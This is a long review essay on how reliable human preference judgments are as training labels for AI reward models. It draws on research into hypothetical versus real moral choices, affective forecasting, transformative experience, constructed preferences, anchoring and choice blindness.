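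The researchers then offered everyone the same choice again. About a third switched, mainly to spread the pain more evenly. One participant said, "I consciously decided to do the opposite of what I had done before." Others thought a pair would suffer less because they had each other, and some did not want to make the decision.

According to Bostyn, a person's first choice did not help predict the second, even though two thirds of people chose the same way twice. Chance alone would produce about that much repetition. If 77% of people pick the same option in each round, regardless of what they did before, about 35% will switch. When one answer is popular, giving the same answer twice is therefore weak evidence that a person follows a fixed principle.

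Someone who switches may be acting on a concern for fairness rather than out of confusion, because by the second round some of the people in the room have already been hurt. A reward model given only the number of people shocked under each option would treat the two choices as contradictory labels and the difference as noise. To learn the preference, it would also need data on who had been shocked earlier.

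In *Consequential Ethical Dilemmas*, a discussion paper from the economists' network IZA, Dickinson (2026) tested whether answers predict choices over a longer period. The 301 participants had answered ordinary trolley dilemmas online four to five years earlier. In the new study, the trolley threatened other participants' $1 bonuses, and pulling the lever sent it down a side track where it might destroy different ones. People who had minimised deaths in every earlier dilemma were about 13 percentage points more likely to minimise lost bonuses every time. In the dilemmas most like the classic trolley problem, where somebody would lose money either way, the difference was only about 7 points and no longer clearly significant. The stakes were also tiny, so the result may not apply to serious harm.

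### Pain against profit

In a trolley problem, the person choosing has nothing to gain. Everyday moral choices often involve temptation, and the gap between what people say and what they do can then be much larger. In *What we say and what we do*, FeldmanHall, Mobbs and colleagues (2012) gave participants £20 and told them that a stranger they had just met would receive 20 electric shocks. Before each shock, participants could pay up to £1 to weaken or cancel it, and then they watched a video of the stranger's hand. At the end, a random multiplier could turn their remaining money into as much as £200. The stranger was working with the researchers, and the videos were prerecorded.

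On average, the 20 people who believed this was happening kept £12.52, while another 26 who read a description and imagined the choice said they would keep £1.53. Everyone in the first group kept some money at the stranger's expense, but only 7% of the second group said they would.

The way the team asked may explain some of the gap. The readers answered one question about whether they would spend the £20 to prevent the shocks or keep it, while the others made 20 separate decisions and could pay part of the price each time. In a follow-up experiment, FeldmanHall and colleagues gave people imagining the choice more and more detail, and their answers moved closer to what people really did.

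The team had also asked 88 people to predict the result, and 74% expected participants to keep less money when the shocks were real. Participants actually kept more, so asking people how far to trust hypothetical answers would not have helped.

### Averages, individuals and reasons

People's answers to a dilemma on paper can match their real behaviour in the average, the ranking of individuals, and the reasons. The averages are the easiest to compare.

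| Experiment | Choice | On paper | In reality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bostyn, Sevenhant and Roets | shock one mouse to spare five | 66% | 84% |
| Colman and colleagues, British participants | take one child's meal to save five | 91% | 80% |
| Colman and colleagues, Chinese participants | take one child's meal to save five | 73% | 49% |
| FeldmanHall and colleagues | keep money and let a stranger suffer | £1.53 of £20 | £12.52 of £20 |

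A reward model that pools everyone's labels is only accurate if the averages are right. In the mouse experiment, the two options' Bradley-Terry scores are 0.66 apart on the paper answers and 1.66 apart on the real choices. Pressing the button scores higher in both, so a model trained on the paper answers would favour the same option, but too weakly. For the Chinese participants, the gap falls from 0.99 on paper to almost exactly zero in the real choices, so a model trained on the paper answers would learn a clear preference that the real choices don't show.

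People's predictions about their own actions can be right on average even when many individual predictions are wrong. If 70 out of 100 people say they would press a button, and 70 later press it, we should still expect 42 of the 100 to act differently from what they said if words and actions are unrelated. Conversely, if everyone kept exactly £11 more than they predicted, the average prediction would be badly wrong, but the predictions would still rank people perfectly from most to least generous.

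This second kind of match matters for a system that serves one person. The 40-year-old woman who would rather have a machine help her dress gains nothing from a correct average if her own answer is wrong. The human-shock experiments and Dickinson's study are mildly encouraging on this point, and the mouse experiment is inconclusive.

The evidence is less encouraging on whether people choose for the same reasons in hypothetical and real dilemmas. In the mouse experiment, students with more psychopathic traits were more willing to sacrifice someone on paper, but these traits did not predict who pressed the real button. Dickinson likewise found that selfish and callous personality traits predicted immoral choices in the earlier hypothetical dilemmas but not in those with real money. People who were better at resisting tempting wrong answers on a reasoning test minimised the loss less consistently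 than others in the hypothetical dilemmas, but more consistently in the real ones.

Physical closeness shows a similar pattern. It is part of what separates the switch dilemma from the footbridge dilemma on paper, but Bostyn, Gouwy and colleagues found that having to act up close rather than from a distance made no significant difference. Colman and colleagues also describe another version of the orphanage experiment, in which participants judged it less acceptable to drag a child's photograph into the path of the threat than to click a switch. How often participants took each action did not differ significantly, though the experiment could have missed a small difference.

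The reasons behind people's choices matter most under distribution shift, because a reward model scores new cases by the features that explained the old ones. Suppose people's answers on paper depend on physical contact, but their actions depend on who has already suffered. A model trained on the paper answers will then mispredict what people do whenever those two features favor different choices, even if it predicted the average correctly in every training case.

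### Which answer should count

So far the real choice has been the standard for judging hypothetical answers, as it is in experiments on payments. That standard is harder to justify for moral questions. The people who kept £12.52 showed what they do when real money is at stake, but presumably few of them would want a machine to learn that a stranger's pain is acceptable if its owner profits. Their calm, hypothetical answers seem a better guide to what they value, and their real choices look more like giving in to temptation.

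The students with the mice had no such temptation, because they gained nothing by pressing the button. They could also see the animals, so they had less need to imagine what was at stake. Bostyn, Sevenhant and Roets suggest that people may misjudge imaginary dilemmas because they have no experience of real ones, or may answer in a way that makes them look virtuous. Either explanation would be a reason to trust the real choice over the hypothetical answer. But the students had 20 seconds and were under stress, so they may have thought less clearly than people answering on paper.

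The *hot-cold empathy gap* is the failure of calm people to appreciate how strong feelings will change their preferences. Colman and colleagues think it could explain both the mouse results and the money results. Even if it explains why the answers differ, we would still have to decide which state of mind deserves more weight.

Developers may not need to know what a labeller would do. In their commentary on the mouse experiment, Białek, Turpin and Fugelsang pointed out that few people ever face such a decision, while nearly everyone judges others who do. Someone who labels an AI system's behaviour is also judging a decision she doesn't have to make. Her view of how the system should act could be sincere and well considered even if she would act differently herself.

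This removes one objection to answers given on paper, but people may still fail to imagine the situation accurately. In *The outlandish, the realistic, and the real* (2014), Gold, Pulford and Colman warn that extreme and unfamiliar cases may trigger unusual ways of thinking. They found that people judged a written dilemma differently from a real one in which quiz participants could lose their winnings. A labeller who reads about a machine's decision might therefore judge it differently if she watched it happen.

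Philosophers also disagree about whether stable, well-informed judgments are a good guide. Königs, in *Of trolleys and self-driving cars*, contrasts an optimistic view, that people's verdicts differ between trolley cases because of morally relevant differences, with a pessimistic view that they do not. If the pessimists are right, a reward model that rewarded diverting the trolley with a switch but penalized pushing someone off a footbridge to stop it would be reproducing a human quirk, even if its labels accurately recorded people's judgments.

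A designer could at least show people their written answers next to their actual choices and ask whether they stand by what they did. Someone who kept the money might be ashamed of it, in which case the written answer is the better label. The participant who deliberately reversed a choice in order to share out the pain would probably defend it, in which case the written question was flawed because it left out who had already been hurt.

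## Predicted feelings compared with later experience

Experiments with real payments and real dilemmas test how well people predict their choices. Even if the 40-year-old woman does choose the machine, she may have been wrong about how life with it would feel.

Psychologists call such predictions *affective forecasts*. To test these forecasts, psychologists ask people how happy they will be at a set time after some event. Once the event has happened, they ask the same people or a comparable group how happy they are. The most common finding, called the *impact bias*, is that people overestimate how strongly, or for how long, an event will affect them.

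### Break-ups, tenure and an election

Gilbert, Pinel and colleagues (1998), in *Immune Neglect*, asked students at the University of Texas to rate their happiness from 1 to 7. The 194 students who had never been through a break-up averaged 5.27 and predicted an average of 3.89 for two months after one. But the 36 students whose relationship had ended within the past two months averaged 5.42. Predictions about starting a relationship were more accurate. Students without a partner predicted an average of 5.79 for six months into a relationship, and students in relationships of six months or less reported 5.91.

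Gilbert and colleagues point out that the two groups may have differed in other ways. Some students had ended the relationship themselves, and those who would take a break-up hardest may have avoided the risk of one. The team therefore studied an unwanted event, being refused tenure (a permanent post). Assistant professors predicted an average happiness of 3.42 over the five years after a refusal, while professors whose university had refused them within the past five years reported 4.71. That second group had only seven people, too few to show that refusal did no lasting harm. The forecasts for years six to ten were close to what people reported, so the assistant professors expected to recover, but more slowly than people seemed to.

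In the third study, the same people made the forecast and lived through the event, so differences between two groups of people cannot explain the result. After voting in the 1994 election for governor of Texas, supporters of Ann Richards predicted that their rating a month after a defeat would be 4.07. She lost, and a month later their rating was 5.33, slightly higher than on election day. Their opinion of the winner, George Bush, had also improved more than they expected. The team reached only 25 of the original 57 voters for the follow-up.

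### Why the forecasts miss

One explanation is *focalism*, the tendency to think only about the event and forget what else will be going on. Wilson, Wheatley and colleagues (2000) tested this in *Focalism* with 27 college football fans. About two months before a game, roughly half of them estimated how many hours they would spend on classes, meals, friends and other activities on a day soon after the game. All of them then predicted how happy they would be after a win and after a loss.

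The team won, but fans who had not filled in the diary were less happy the next day than they had predicted. On a nine-point scale, they had expected to be 1.43 points above their usual happiness and were 0.14 points below it. Fans who had filled in the diary expected to be only 0.08 points above and were 0.54 below, a difference small enough to be chance. This test of accuracy was small, but an earlier study with 88 fans also found that the diary made forecasts more moderate. In a separate study, Wilson and colleagues asked fans on the Monday or Tuesday after a game what they had been thinking about that day, and only 3 of 283 answers mentioned the game.

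Another explanation is that people forget how good they are at explaining away bad news. Gilbert and colleagues call this *immune neglect*, by analogy with the immune system. To isolate it, they had 78 women apply for a small paid job and then rejected all of them. Half believed that one business student had made the decision after hearing answers to barely relevant questions, while the rest believed that three students had independently agreed based on answers to good questions. An unfair rejection is easier to dismiss, so it should hurt less after some time to think.

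The applicants who made forecasts did not foresee this difference and expected to be about two points less happy on a ten-point scale ten minutes after either kind of rejection. They were 1.26 points below their starting level after the fair decision and exactly at that level after the unfair one. They all knew what the event would involve, and nothing else happened during the ten minutes, so focalism cannot explain the errors in their forecasts.

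But immune neglect probably caused only part of the error. The applicants also expected a drop of two points immediately after the news, but the actual drop was between 0.4 and 0.7. Most of the overestimate was therefore present before they had much time to explain the news away.

If people adapt to serious trouble because it is serious, they may adapt less to minor trouble. *Affective forecasting* (Happier Lives Institute, 2025) includes this effect in its list of known forecasting problems and calls it the *region-beta paradox*, in which intense feelings fade sooner than mild ones. A household robot that slightly irritates people every day might therefore do more harm than one that fails badly once, although most people would predict the opposite.

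*Projection bias* works differently. People exaggerate how much their future tastes will resemble their present ones, so the error can go in either direction. Wilson and Gilbert (2005) give the examples of shoppers who have just eaten and underestimate how much they will want ice cream later in the week, and of heroin users who have just injected and underestimate their later craving. The economists Loewenstein, O'Donoghue and Rabin put the idea into a formula in 2003. If u(c, s) is the value of c to a person in state s, then someone who is now in state s′ predicts

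predicted value = (1 − α) u(c, s) + α u(c, s′)

where α runs from 0 (no bias) to 1 (the person assumes that nothing about her will change). Suppose a meal is worth 10 to a woman when she is hungry and 2 when she is full. If she has just eaten and α is 0.4, she predicts that a meal will be worth 6.8 to her when she is next hungry.

In 1998, Read and van Leeuwen isolated this effect by asking office workers, either when they were hungry or after they had recently eaten, to choose a snack for delivery a week later. When delivery was set for a time of day when people are usually hungry, 78% of the hungry workers chose an unhealthy snack, compared with 56% of those who had recently eaten. A healthy, rested labeller who answers questions about illness, old age or loneliness is similarly predicting what they would want in a state they are not in.

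### A dispute about the question

Levine, Lench and colleagues (2012), in *Accuracy and Artifact*, argued that much of the impact bias comes from how researchers measure it. In a typical study, the researcher says "imagine that your candidate has lost" and then asks "in general, how happy will you feel?" People may take this to mean how happy they will feel about the result. After the election, the researcher asks them how happy they are in general without mentioning the election, so the forecast and the later report may measure different things.

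Levine and colleagues ran five studies of how accurately people predict their feelings. In the first, 394 students predicted how they would feel if Barack Obama won the 2008 election. John McCain's supporters later reported being much happier in general than they had predicted, but their forecasts almost exactly matched how happy they said they were about Obama's victory. Obama's supporters overestimated their general happiness but slightly underestimated their happiness about the result.

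The second study asked 200 students how they had understood the forecasting question. Of those asked how they would feel "in general", 75% to 81% (depending on the wording of the options) said they thought the question was about the election.

In the third study, 181 students predicted how they would feel about an exam grade, and most of them got a lower grade than they expected. Those who answered the usual question predicted a general happiness of 4.42 out of 9 and later reported 6.36. Others were first asked how they would feel about the grade itself and whether it would affect their overall mood, which made the meaning of "in general" clearer. They predicted 5.40 and reported 6.03, so the error shrank by two thirds. In a fourth study, with 163 students, these extra questions reduced the share who misread "in general" as being about the grade from 63% to 39% on one measure and from 57%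 to 32% on another.

The fifth was a meta-analysis of 84 studies with 9,870 participants. It measured overestimation as the gap between predicted and reported feelings, divided by how widely people's answers varied. By convention, a value of 0.2 is small and 0.8 is large.

| What people reported | Soon after the event | After a delay |
|---|---|---|
| feelings in general | 0.16 | 0.80 |
| feelings about the event | −0.01 | 0.37 |

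Only the 0.80 was statistically distinguishable from zero, and most of the studies had used that combination.

Wilson and Gilbert replied in *The impact bias is alive and well* (2013) that the meta-analysis had left out many contrary studies, misclassified others, combined conditions designed to have opposite effects, and miscoded some results. With their corrections, the 0.37 rose to 0.53 and the −0.01 rose to 0.50, or to 0.35 without the most disputed studies. On these figures, people overestimate their feelings about an event, even immediately after it.

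Levine, Lench and colleagues (2013), in *Like Schrödinger's Cat, the Impact Bias Is Both Dead and Alive*, rejected several of these corrections. They pointed out that even with Wilson and Gilbert's coding, the gap was largest for general feelings after a delay. They also ran an experiment to test whether a few minutes count as a delay. People who read a summary of an article about a child's death predicted that the full article would leave them at an average of 4.92 on a nine-point scale of bad feeling. People who read the full article averaged 4.33 if they rated their feelings at once, 3.41 if they first answered two questions about the writing, and 2.93 if they first watched a dull two-minute video.

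This experiment partly supports both sides. The forecast was fairly close to what people felt while the story was on their minds, as Levine and colleagues had argued, although a modest overestimate remains possible. But much of the feeling faded within two minutes. Levine and colleagues accept that people overestimate how much an event will change their overall happiness. The disagreement is about how well people predict how they will feel when they are thinking about the event, and the studies that varied only the question favour Levine and colleagues on this point.

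AI developers would have to decide whether they want to know how pleased people would be with a product or how happy they would be overall. If developers ask people how happy they would be with a robot that did all the housework, most will probably say how pleased they would be with the robot. Their answers could predict customer reviews well but be a poor guide to whether the household would be happier.

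### Right on average, wrong about individuals

As with moral choices, how accurate people's forecasts of their feelings are depends on how accuracy is measured. Mathieu and Gosling (2012) distinguished *absolute accuracy*, which is how close forecasts come to what people later report, from *relative accuracy*, which is how well forecasts rank people by the feelings they later report.

As Levine and colleagues report, Mathieu and Gosling found an average correlation of 0.28 between predicted and experienced feelings across 16 studies. If ratings are normally distributed, this means that whichever of two people predicts more happiness will be the happier one about 59% of the time, compared with 50% for a coin toss.

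In the 2008 election study, students' predicted and later feelings about the result had a correlation of 0.89. But that figure combines both candidates' supporters, and it was easy to predict that Obama's supporters would be happier about his victory than McCain's. In the exam study, students' forecasts of their feelings about the grade were very accurate on average, but the correlation between individual students' forecasts and their later feelings was only 0.31, partly because "lower than expected" could mean a slightly worse grade or a failed exam.

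Training a reward model on pairwise comparisons requires each person to rank the outcomes correctly. An error that raises every forecast equally doesn't change the ranking, but the job applicants' error would. A labeller who expected both kinds of rejection to hurt equally would call the comparison a tie, even though only one hurt ten minutes later.

### Ordinary days and unfamiliar events

*Affective Forecasting Accuracy in Everyday Life* points out that most of this research concerns rare and important events such as elections and break-ups. According to The Decision Lab's *Why do we overestimate our emotional reactions to future events?*, two studies that Moeck and colleagues published in 2026 found that people predicted their feelings about normal days and everyday annoyances fairly well, with smaller errors than for major events. Dore et al. (2016) note that forecasting errors are especially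 likely for events people have little experience of, so answers to preference queries about new technology may be prone to them.

Recent studies have measured other feelings besides happiness, and the direction of the error depends on the feeling. In 2021 Aitken and colleagues found that people about to run a race overestimated how nervous and frustrated they would be, but underestimated how confident and proud they would be. Few recent studies have measured quiet feelings such as contentment, although living with a machine for years would probably involve more of these than excitement or anger.

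The errors vary between people too. Rizeq (2024), in *Affective forecasting and psychopathology*, reviewed studies of forecasting and mental health and found that people with more severe symptoms generally predicted stronger feelings, with some notable exceptions. Ten of the studies measured only the forecasts and not the later feelings, so they cannot show whether these people were wrong. But if some labellers exaggerate more than others, applying the same correction to everyone will fail here too.

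### Healthy people's ratings of illness

Health economists have studied a similar problem for decades, because governments use ratings of illness to decide which treatments to pay for. In the *time trade-off* method, a person who thinks ten years with a condition are as good as eight years in full health gives the condition a value of 0.8. In a 1978 study by Sackett and Torrance, members of the public valued a lifetime of kidney dialysis at 0.39, while dialysis patients valued it at 0.56. But when Peeters and Stiggelbout pooled comparisons of this kind in 2010, patients' time trade-off values were only about 0.05 higher on average.

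Predicted moods can differ greatly from the moods people report. In a 2005 study, Riis and colleagues gave dialysis patients and healthy people handheld computers that prompted them to rate their mood several times a day for a week. The patients' moods were nearly as good as the healthy group's, although the healthy group had expected people on dialysis to be much less happy.

Researchers have proposed several explanations:

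- Healthy people neglect adaptation. They imagine the first weeks of an illness and assume that the tenth year will feel the same.
- They focus on the illness and forget that patients still have friends, meals and television. However, when Ubel and colleagues asked healthy people in 2001 to think about other parts of life, their ratings did not move closer to patients' ratings.
- They picture a different condition. Gilbert and colleagues note that "going blind" can mean slowly losing one's sight to a congenital defect or losing it suddenly in a fire.
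- Patients use the scale differently. Someone who compares herself with sicker patients may call her health "good" without feeling as well as a healthy person who uses the same word.
- Patients' values change. A former runner may come to care more about music, and so lose less by being unable to run.

Inexperience doesn't fully explain why people rate a health condition lower than current patients do. In 2006, Smith and colleagues compared current and former patients with a colostomy, an opening in the abdomen through which the bowel empties into a bag. The former patients, whose colostomies had been surgically reversed, rated life with one lower than current patients did. They had experienced it themselves, so they must have misremembered it, judged it by different standards, or changed what they valued.

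The dialysis results also show the difference between decision utility and experienced utility. Patients whose mood is almost normal may still be willing to give up years of life to be free of the disease. They may want to travel, work or stop being a burden, and a mood rating would not capture those wishes. A system that used only mood ratings would assign little value to curing them.

### Experiences that change the person

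In the cases so far, people could have forecast their feelings correctly but made mistakes. In *Transformative Experience* (2014), the philosopher L. A. Paul argues that for some choices, the person choosing cannot make a correct forecast. Her best-known example is an offer to become a vampire. Your friends have all accepted and say they love it, but they also say that no human can understand what it is like. Her main real-life example is having a first child.

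Paul separates two kinds of change. An experience is *epistemically transformative* if a person cannot know what it is like without having it, as with tasting a durian fruit for the first time. It is *personally transformative* if it changes what she cares about most. A durian rarely does that, but a child often does. The argument then runs as follows:

1. To choose rationally in the standard way, a person assigns a value to each possible outcome, weights it by its probability, and picks the option with the highest total.
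2. In choices about how to live, much of that value depends on what the outcome would be like for her.
3. If the outcome is epistemically transformative, she cannot know what it would be like, so she cannot assign the value.
4. If it is also personally transformative, she faces a further problem, because the person who lives with the outcome will not have the preferences of the person who chose it.

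Neither thinking harder nor wording the question better would help. Paul suggests that people can still choose rationally if they choose in order to discover what the new life is like and who they would become.

Several philosophers reply that a person can assign a value to an experience without knowing what it is like. Richard Pettigrew treats that value as another uncertain quantity. Suppose surveys of parents convince a woman that there is a 70% chance that having a child would be worth 8 to her and a 30% chance that it would be worth −4. The expected value is 0.7 × 8 − 0.3 × 4 = 4.4, which she can compare with the value of staying childless. Paul answers that she would then be deciding about her own life as if she were a stranger in a data set. This is a real drawback, but it concerns authenticity more than accuracy, and accuracy matters more for a learning system.

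Elizabeth Barnes questions the second step, arguing that some women know they do not want children because of the other things they want to do, and can know this without any idea of what motherhood feels like. This seems right for people with firm commitments, but it helps less with people who would have decided mainly on how life would feel.

The change in preferences is harder to deal with. In *Choosing for Changing Selves* (2019), Pettigrew proposes giving some weight to what a person values now and some to what she will value later. This makes the calculation possible, but someone still has to choose the weights. The illness ratings pose the same problem in practice. If patients are content because their values have changed, a healthy person's rating and a patient's rating could both be accurate.

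### Which questions about AI are like this

In most preference queries, such as comparing two chatbot replies or saying whether a robot should knock before it comes in, the labeller can imagine both options well enough, and neither will change who she is. Her forecast of how she will feel may still be wrong in the ordinary ways, for example when she rates an AI system's advice before its results are known.

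The 40-year-old woman has never had a machine help her dress, but people who depend on carers can tell her what it is like to need help, and the machine's first users will be able to tell her what it is like to use. Pettigrew's method works here because she or the system can learn from these reports. A society in which nobody has to work is a harder case, because retired people and heirs have only lived without needing a job while many other people still needed one.

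Paul's argument applies fully to changes that nobody has lived through and that could alter what people value, such as growing up from infancy with an AI companion or having an implant that lets a person share memories with a machine. The statistical reply does not work for these changes because there are no earlier users to survey, and a labeller's answer mostly reflects her present values.

Waiting to hear from the first users would provide some of the missing information, but it would not settle the matter, because someone who has spent twenty years with an AI companion may approve of it either because it was good for her or because it shaped the standards by which she judges it. Training a system to earn people's later approval would reward it in both cases.

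## Experiments that change the question and watch the answer

Researchers cannot check a forecast of someone's feelings until the event happens, but they can ask for the forecast in two different ways. If the 40-year-old woman has a definite preference between a machine and a stranger, she should give the same answer both times.

Standard theories of choice assume that a person's preferences don't depend on how the question is asked. *The Construction of Preference* (Slovic, 1995) divides this assumption into two parts. *Description invariance* means that rewording the options does not change which one a person prefers. *Procedure invariance* means that her preference stays the same whether she picks an option, scores each one or names a price. Reward modeling depends on both, because it treats every label as evidence about the same score r.

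### Preferences recalled or put together on the spot

Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein set out an early version of the theory of constructed preferences in *Knowing What You Want* (1988, first published in 1980). They asked what happens when respondents do not know what they want, whereas most people who study values assume that careful questioning brings out opinions respondents already hold. When respondents are unsure, a question can confuse them, which produces random error, or suggest a correct answer, which produces systematic error. It can also make a vague feeling look like a clear opinion, because respondents have to say something definite. A preference query with two buttons and no way to decline does this whenever a labeller is undecided.

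Slovic thinks the evidence best fits the view that people often make up a preference while answering a question about it. He compares this with two other views: that people simply know what they want, and that a preference already exists but we measure it with some error.

People make choices using whatever shortcut suits the task, rather than consulting a master list of preferences. Payne, Bettman and Johnson called someone who does this an "adaptive decision maker". People may look only at the most important feature, ignore features that the options share, or start from a number in the question and adjust it. Time pressure, complexity and the form of the answer all affect which shortcut they use, so changing the format can change the answer even when the options stay the same.

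The economist Charles Plott defended the opposite view in *Rational Individual Behavior in Markets and Social Choice Processes* (1996). Under his *discovered preference hypothesis*, people have consistent preferences but need practice and feedback to find out what they are. Braga and Starmer explain in *Preference Anomalies, Preference Elicitation and the Discovered Preference Hypothesis* (2005) that, if Plott is right, strange survey answers would be errors in what people state, and the standard theory would survive.

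Both theories predict that beginners will contradict themselves, but they differ on the effect of practice. If people discover a preference they already had, their starting point should not affect the answer they settle on. If they construct one, they could settle on different answers for accidental reasons and keep them.

### Choosing one bet and putting a higher price on the other

The classic test is Lichtenstein and Slovic's *Reversals of Preference Between Bids and Choices in Gambling Decisions* (1971). In one pair of bets, the safe bet gave a 99% chance of winning $4 and a 1% chance of losing $1. The long shot gave a 33% chance of winning $16 and a 67% chance of losing $2. Both were worth about $3.95 on average. Participants chose one bet from each of 12 pairs, and about an hour later named the lowest price at which they would sell each bet. The published figures cover six pairs that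 had no bets in common, and the other six gave nearly identical results.

Participants chose the safe bet about half the time, but when they did, they usually put a higher price on the long shot. Lichtenstein and Slovic repeated the experiment with buying prices, and again with 14 men who played the bets for real money on a roulette wheel.

| Price requested | Money | People | Chose the safe bet but priced the long shot higher | Chose the long shot but priced the safe bet higher |
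|---|---|---|---|---|
| selling | imaginary | 173 | 83% | 6% |
| buying | imaginary | 66 | 51% | 27% |
| selling | real | 14 | 56% | 11% |

Carelessness cannot explain this pattern. Suppose a person truly prefers the safe bet with probability p, and makes mistakes at one fixed rate when choosing and at another when pricing. When Lichtenstein and Slovic fitted this model to their data, they got values of p(1 − p) between 0.27 and 0.32, but p(1 − p) cannot exceed 0.25. The closest possible fit is p = 0.5, which predicts that the two kinds of reversal are equally common.

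Inconsistent answers can also cost people money. Suppose a man would rather play the safe bet but prices it at $4 and the long shot at $8. An experimenter sells him the long shot for $8, lets him swap it for the safe bet, and buys that from him for $4. He now has no bet and is $4 poorer, and his answers imply that he should agree to do it again. Lichtenstein and Slovic interviewed 11 of the 14 men who had played for real money. Six changed an answer after a little persuasion, and three more did so after hearing how this trick works. Two insisted that their original answers reflected how they felt.

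In 1979, Plott and another economist, David Grether, ran a version meant to discredit the finding. They controlled for 13 possible flaws, including the chance that people behave oddly around psychologists, but the reversals persisted.

People seem to reverse their preferences because they price bets differently from how they choose between them. To set a price, they start from the amount they could win and lower it, but not far enough. In a 1990 experiment that Slovic describes, nearly two thirds of reversals came from overpricing the long shot, and only 10% came from preferences that were actually circular. When the prizes were things like cinema passes and restaurant dinners, reversals fell from 41% to 24%, as expected if people focus on dollar amounts when asked for a price in dollars.

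Asking people to choose between options also creates a bias, because they give extra weight to whichever feature seems most important. In a problem about road safety, 67% of people chose the programme that saved more lives at a higher cost per life. Others saw the same programmes with one number missing and filled in the value that would make the two equally good. The values they gave implied that only 4% would choose that programme.

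A pairwise label is a choice, so it probably gives extra weight to the feature that labellers find easiest to defend. For a chatbot reply, that might be safety or factual accuracy. A price or a score would give more weight to other features. Neither format is known to give the true weights, but a developer who pools both kinds of label could train a reward model on two different trade-offs between features. A single label can also combine the two formats. Whitfill and Slocum's labellers picked the better reply and then priced the improvement, so the direction of each label came from a choice and its size from a price.

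### Prices that start from an arbitrary number

Ariely, Loewenstein and Prelec, in *Coherent Arbitrariness* (2003), asked 55 business students whether they would buy various products at a price in dollars equal to the last two digits of their social security number. The students then stated the most they would pay, knowing that they might have to buy. Those whose digits were in the highest fifth offered an average of $56 for a cordless keyboard, while those in the lowest fifth offered $16.

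Relative prices were much more consistent. Students in the lowest fifth offered $8.64 for an ordinary wine and $11.73 for a rare one, while those in the highest fifth offered $27.91 and $37.55. Both groups offered about 35% more for the rare wine, although the highest fifth offered about three times as much for each bottle. Johansson, Hall and Chater (2011), in *Preference Change Through Choice*, point out that an accidental starting point like this can persist through a long series of decisions, which then look like stable preferences.

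Later studies mostly found weaker effects. Fudenberg, Levine and Maniadis repeated the manipulation and found very weak effects on prices for ordinary goods and none on prices for lotteries, according to the abstract that Collins quotes in *Replicating anchoring effects*. *The robustness of anchoring effects on preferential judgments* (Yoon, Fong and Dimoka, 2019) describes earlier results on preferences as inconsistent, although anchoring is robust in its classic tasks. *Anchoring in Economics* (Maniadis) pooled 53 studies and found a moderate effect overall, smaller than in the early reports. Financial incentives made no discernible difference. Arbitrary numbers probably influence the prices people state, but the threefold gap is not a reliable estimate of how much.

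This is a reason to train AI systems on comparisons rather than absolute scores. If an example in the instructions uses $5 or a rating of 8 out of 10, labellers may start from that number, but they should still rank the rare wine above the ordinary one. Rescaling each labeller's answers, as Whitfill and Slocum did, would remove the anchor's effect only if the anchor had raised all of that person's prices by the same proportion.

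### One option at a time, or two

In *The Evaluability Hypothesis* (1996), Christopher Hsee asked people how much they would pay for second-hand music dictionaries. One had 10,000 entries and was like new, and the other had 20,000 entries and a torn cover. People who saw both offered an average of $19 for the smaller dictionary and $27 for the larger one. People who saw only one offered an average of $24 if it was the smaller dictionary and $20 if it was the larger.

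Anyone can see that a torn cover is bad, but few people know whether 10,000 entries is a lot for a music dictionary, so the number has little effect on their judgment until they can compare it with another dictionary's. Similarly, a labeller who rates one household robot at a time may react strongly to its ugly casing and ignore a figure for how often it drops things.

Side-by-side comparison makes it easier to judge features that are important but hard to evaluate alone, but it can also exaggerate small differences that nobody would notice in use. A user normally receives one reply or lives with one robot, so the difference that decides a comparison may not affect her experience. The dictionary's torn cover matters less than missing entries if the owner often looks up obscure terms, but not if the dictionary only sits on a shelf. Which format to trust depends on whether the feature people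 overlook when judging an option alone will affect the user later, which the label doesn't record.

### Risks on paper and risks met in practice

Questions about unfamiliar technology often involve rare accidents. Hertwig, Barron, Weber and Erev compared two ways of learning about such risks in *Decisions from Experience and the Effect of Rare Events in Risky Choice* (2004). One group read the probabilities, while the other sampled outcomes by pressing buttons on a screen as often as they liked before making one choice that counted.

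One problem offered a certain loss of 3 or a 10% chance of losing 32. Of those who read the odds, 64% took the certain loss, compared with 28% of those who learned by sampling. People tend to give a rare event more weight than its probability justifies when they read about it, and less when they learn about it from experience.

Part of the gap arises because people typically sampled each option about seven times. Someone who draws seven times from a gamble with a 10% chance of loss has a 48% chance of never seeing the loss (0.9 to the seventh power). Researchers disagree about how much of the gap remains when everyone sees a representative sample.

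A written query that mentions a one-in-a-thousand fire may therefore make labellers too cautious, and a handful of ordinary video clips may make them too relaxed. ReQueST, though, searches for dangerous states and shows them far more often than they would occur. That is harmless if the user only has to say whether each state is unsafe. But if she has to say whether a machine is worth its risks, the clips could make it seem more dangerous than it is, unless she also learns the true frequency.

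### What practice does to inconsistent answers

Some evidence supports Plott. Chu and Chu (1990) and Cox and Grether (1994) eliminated preference reversals between bets by using markets with repetition, feedback and harsh penalties for inconsistency. Experienced traders also show less of the usual gap between what people would pay for a thing and what they would accept to give it up, but these traders may have been more consistent from the start. In *Does Market Experience Eliminate Market Anomalies?*, List (2011) therefore gave people trading experience as part of the experiment, and found that experience alone could remove the gap.

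More practice does not always help. Braga, Humphrey and Starmer (2009), in *Market experience eliminates some anomalies*, found that a moderate amount of trading removed the usual preference reversals, but further trading produced reversals in the opposite direction. People lowered their bids after a bad outcome, so their prices reflected recent luck as well as what the bet was worth to them.

*Are 'True' Preferences Revealed in Repeated Markets?* (Tufano, 2008) tested more directly whether people discover a price or pick one up from others. In the experiment, 200 students tasted a drink none of them had tried, half vinegar and half Lucozade, and then stated in each of six rounds how much they would need to be paid to drink more. They were randomly assigned to 32 small markets, and the middle bid in each market set its price.

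If the students were discovering their own tastes, the markets' average bids should have stayed similar. In the first round, differences between markets accounted for 17% of the variation in bids, about what chance would produce. By the sixth round they accounted for 57%. Bids had converged within each market, but on different prices in different markets, so a student's final bid depended heavily on which market she had been put in.

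Braga and colleagues found little sign that people followed market prices, so this effect may not be general. But Tufano's result is a reason not to treat agreement as proof of accuracy. If labellers discuss hard cases, or earn more for matching their colleagues, their answers may converge on a view that another team would not have reached.

*Tom Sawyer and the construction of value* (Ariely, Loewenstein and Prelec, 2005) reports that people sometimes could not tell whether an experience was good or bad, even after trying it. Whether the researchers talked about paying for the experience or being paid for it influenced their answers.

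### Defending a choice they never made

In 2005, Petter Johansson, Lars Hall and two colleagues showed people pairs of photographs of faces and asked which was more attractive. The experimenter then used sleight of hand to give them the photograph they had rejected and asked why they had chosen it. Participants noticed 13% of these swaps at the time, and many gave detailed reasons for a choice they had not made. Psychologists call this *choice blindness*. In a later study on moral attitudes, people noticed between a third and a half of the swaps.

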